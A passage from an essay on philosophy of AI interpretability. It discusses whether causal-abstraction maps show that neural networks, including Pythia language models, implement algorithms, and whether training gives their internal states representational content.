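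This result is stronger than Putnam's argument about the rock, because the map is correct for every swap as well as for the ordinary runs. Each variable also has its own coordinates, which seems to meet Chalmers's requirement of separate components. But the coordinates exist only after the map has mixed the units together, and the map can be as complicated as a list of every input.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be found in practice. They trained small networks, with three layers of 16 units, to over 99 per cent accuracy on the pairs task. With linear maps, the swaps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two. With non-linear maps, which were themselves neural networks, the swaps worked almost perfectly in all three. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the variables were easiest to find in the early layers.

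They then tried networks whose weights were still random. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy, although these networks had never learned to compare anything.

Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete a sentence that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached 100 per cent in untrained models of every size.

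The untrained networks don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, since they can't do the task. They also don't satisfy the definition of causal abstraction, which, as Sutter and colleagues note, requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs for ordinary inputs. The experiments therefore show that a high score for swaps is not enough evidence that a network implements the algorithm, because the map can supply an ability that the network lacks. Researchers can deal with this by also checking that the network gives the right answers without any swaps.

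That check doesn't help with the theorem itself, which concerns networks that do solve the task. One network might compare each pair separately while another has memorised every answer. If both meet the theorem's assumptions, an unrestricted map can find B1 and B2 in either network.

Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. In the pairs task, this was true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object before comparing anything. Its score stayed at around 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small in this case, because the network's states did seem to contain the first object's identity. For the other algorithms, complex maps were easy enough to learn.

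### Linear maps and new inputs

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. This would exclude a circuit that Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. One part of the circuit records whether the first pair matches, but it isn't connected to the output. A separate part computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and no part records whether the second pair matches.

A map can still construct B2 by giving it the value "match" when the first pair matches and the answer is yes, or when the first pair doesn't match and the answer is no. For (a, a, b, c), the first part has the value "match" and the answer is no, so B2 correctly gets the value "no match". But to change B2, a researcher has to change the part that computes the answer. No linear map can construct B2 from these two parts, for the same reason a linear classifier can't detect that exactly one of two cells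 is active.

Linear maps have some support beyond the fact that they exclude awkward cases. As with neurons, later units can easily use whatever a weighted sum makes available. In the largest Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found that the score for linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. They felt that this favoured linear maps but couldn't give a formal argument for it. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task themselves.

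The more serious objection is that some networks use codes that aren't linear. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a state stood for the symbol and its size for the symbol's position. In a made-up example, a symbol adds 1 along its own line if it is in first position and 10 if it is in second, so the possible totals are 0, 1, 10 and 11. The symbol is in first position when the total is 1 or 11, and no linear function of the total can separate those values from 0 and 10. The networks' later layers did use these states, so a rule that allowed only linear maps would miss a real code. As of 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

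They think the choice of maps should depend on what we want to explain. On their view, even the circuit without a part for B2 implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a map exists that would let someone control the circuit as the algorithm prescribes. But they doubt that the algorithm explains how the circuit works. Researchers have usually seen only a small sample of what a network does, and a good explanation should help them predict the rest.

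Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and also knows up from down. If the child uses B1 and B2, we would expect the child to answer correctly when the second pair is arrows. If the child fails, the state we took for B2 doesn't represent matching in general, though it may represent matching for a narrower range of objects.

The same idea gives a reason to restrict maps without assuming linearity. A map should work on kinds of input that weren't used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the sentences about giving. In their main experiments, they scored the maps on new sentences, but these could contain names from the training sentences. When they trained and tested the map on different sets of names, the score fell sharply. A lookup table would fail in the same way, because it has no entries for names missing from its training examples. If a non-linear map passed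 this test, there would be good reason to think it shows how the network works.

The test depends on someone deciding which inputs are different enough to count as new, and a map that works for new names might fail for sentences in another language. More than one algorithm can also perform well on the test. An algorithm that uses only B1 and then works out the answer in a single step can fit the same network as one that uses both B1 and B2.

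We can't accept Geiger and colleagues' minimal notion of implementation and also say that a state represents whatever its role in an implemented algorithm implies, because a network would then represent far too much. They recognise this, and their account of content also starts from inputs and outputs whose content is already settled. In the pairs task, if the third and fourth inputs represent faces, a state that has the role of B2 represents whether the faces match. But the small networks that Sutter and colleagues trained received each object as a list of four numbers, and nothing in the network's structure determines whether those lists represent faces, shapes or only themselves.

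### Can training give a state its function?

Many philosophers think a state also needs a function in order to represent something. The toad's signal got its function from natural selection. A neural network did not evolve, but it was trained, and Shea holds that learning can provide functions as natural selection does. On this view, the state for B2 could represent whether the second pair matches, because the state's relation to matching pairs explains how the network came to give the right answers.

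This would explain why an untrained network doesn't represent whether pairs match, even if a map scores highly on it. No process has favoured any of the network's states because of what they correlate with. A network that got the same weights as a trained one by chance would be in the same position as the swamp toad.

Harding thinks functions are in one way easier to identify in machine learning than in biology, because training explicitly reduces a measure of error. But language models usually go through several stages of training with different measures. They can also learn tasks that appear only in the text a user gives them, without any change in their weights, and Harding doesn't know whether this learning should count when identifying their functions. She leaves such questions open by stipulating the task she wants to explain.

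Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, agree that Shea's account could apply to large models. They criticise a different argument, made in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). That paper reports that as models become larger and more capable, their internal states become more alike in structure. If one model has similar states for two pictures, another tends to as well. The paper explains this by proposing that the models are all coming closer to the structure of a single reality.

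Landau and Keren reply that structural similarity doesn't determine what the states represent or distinguish true states from false ones. Two networks that both treat a crescent and a half-moon as matching would be perfectly similar in that respect, so comparing them would reveal no error. Some of the reported similarity may also be accidental. Landau and Keren cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they controlled for this, many of the similarities disappeared, but some local ones remained.

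Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that current theories can explain how any system first comes to represent things in a demanding sense. Wu accepts that training produces "statistical encodings", which are states that compress regularities in data, and doesn't object to calling these representations. In the demanding sense, a representation must be directed at something, later operations must be sensitive to what it is about, and errors must count as failures under the system's own organisation. Wu also argues that Dretske's account of learning assumes a system that already has the causal and functional structure needed to acquire functions.

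That last argument has less force for a neural network. We know that before training there were only random weights and a rule for changing them, and neither needs a state with content. The demand for sensitivity to content is harder to assess. Wu contrasts this sensitivity with sensitivity to a state's position in a statistical space. In the two-unit network, the later layers respond to the coordinate q in the same way whichever objects produced it. For example, the states produced by (d, e, f, f) and (d, e, g, g) have the same effect, and in both inputs the second pair matches. So the later layers respond to a state's position, but they also treat states alike when those states would have the same content.

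The requirement about failure is the hardest for the trained network to meet. During training, a program compares each answer with the correct one and changes the weights, so errors have consequences. This process happens within the system only if we count the training program as part of it. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, a wrong answer changes nothing in the network. Bickhard's theory similarly requires that a failure be available to the system itself. For Shea, a history of feedback can be enough, and a state can be false even if nothing will ever correct it.

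Even if training does give the network a function, it may not be the one the designers intended. Suppose the person who prepared the training examples couldn't tell a crescent from a half-moon and always labelled them as matching. Training then rewarded the network for treating them as a match. By the standard of its training, the network's state is true when it is given a crescent and a half-moon, and a network that told them apart would be wrong. We can call the state false only by appealing to what the designers wanted the labels to record, which brings back the human stipulations that gave the calculator's display its meaning.
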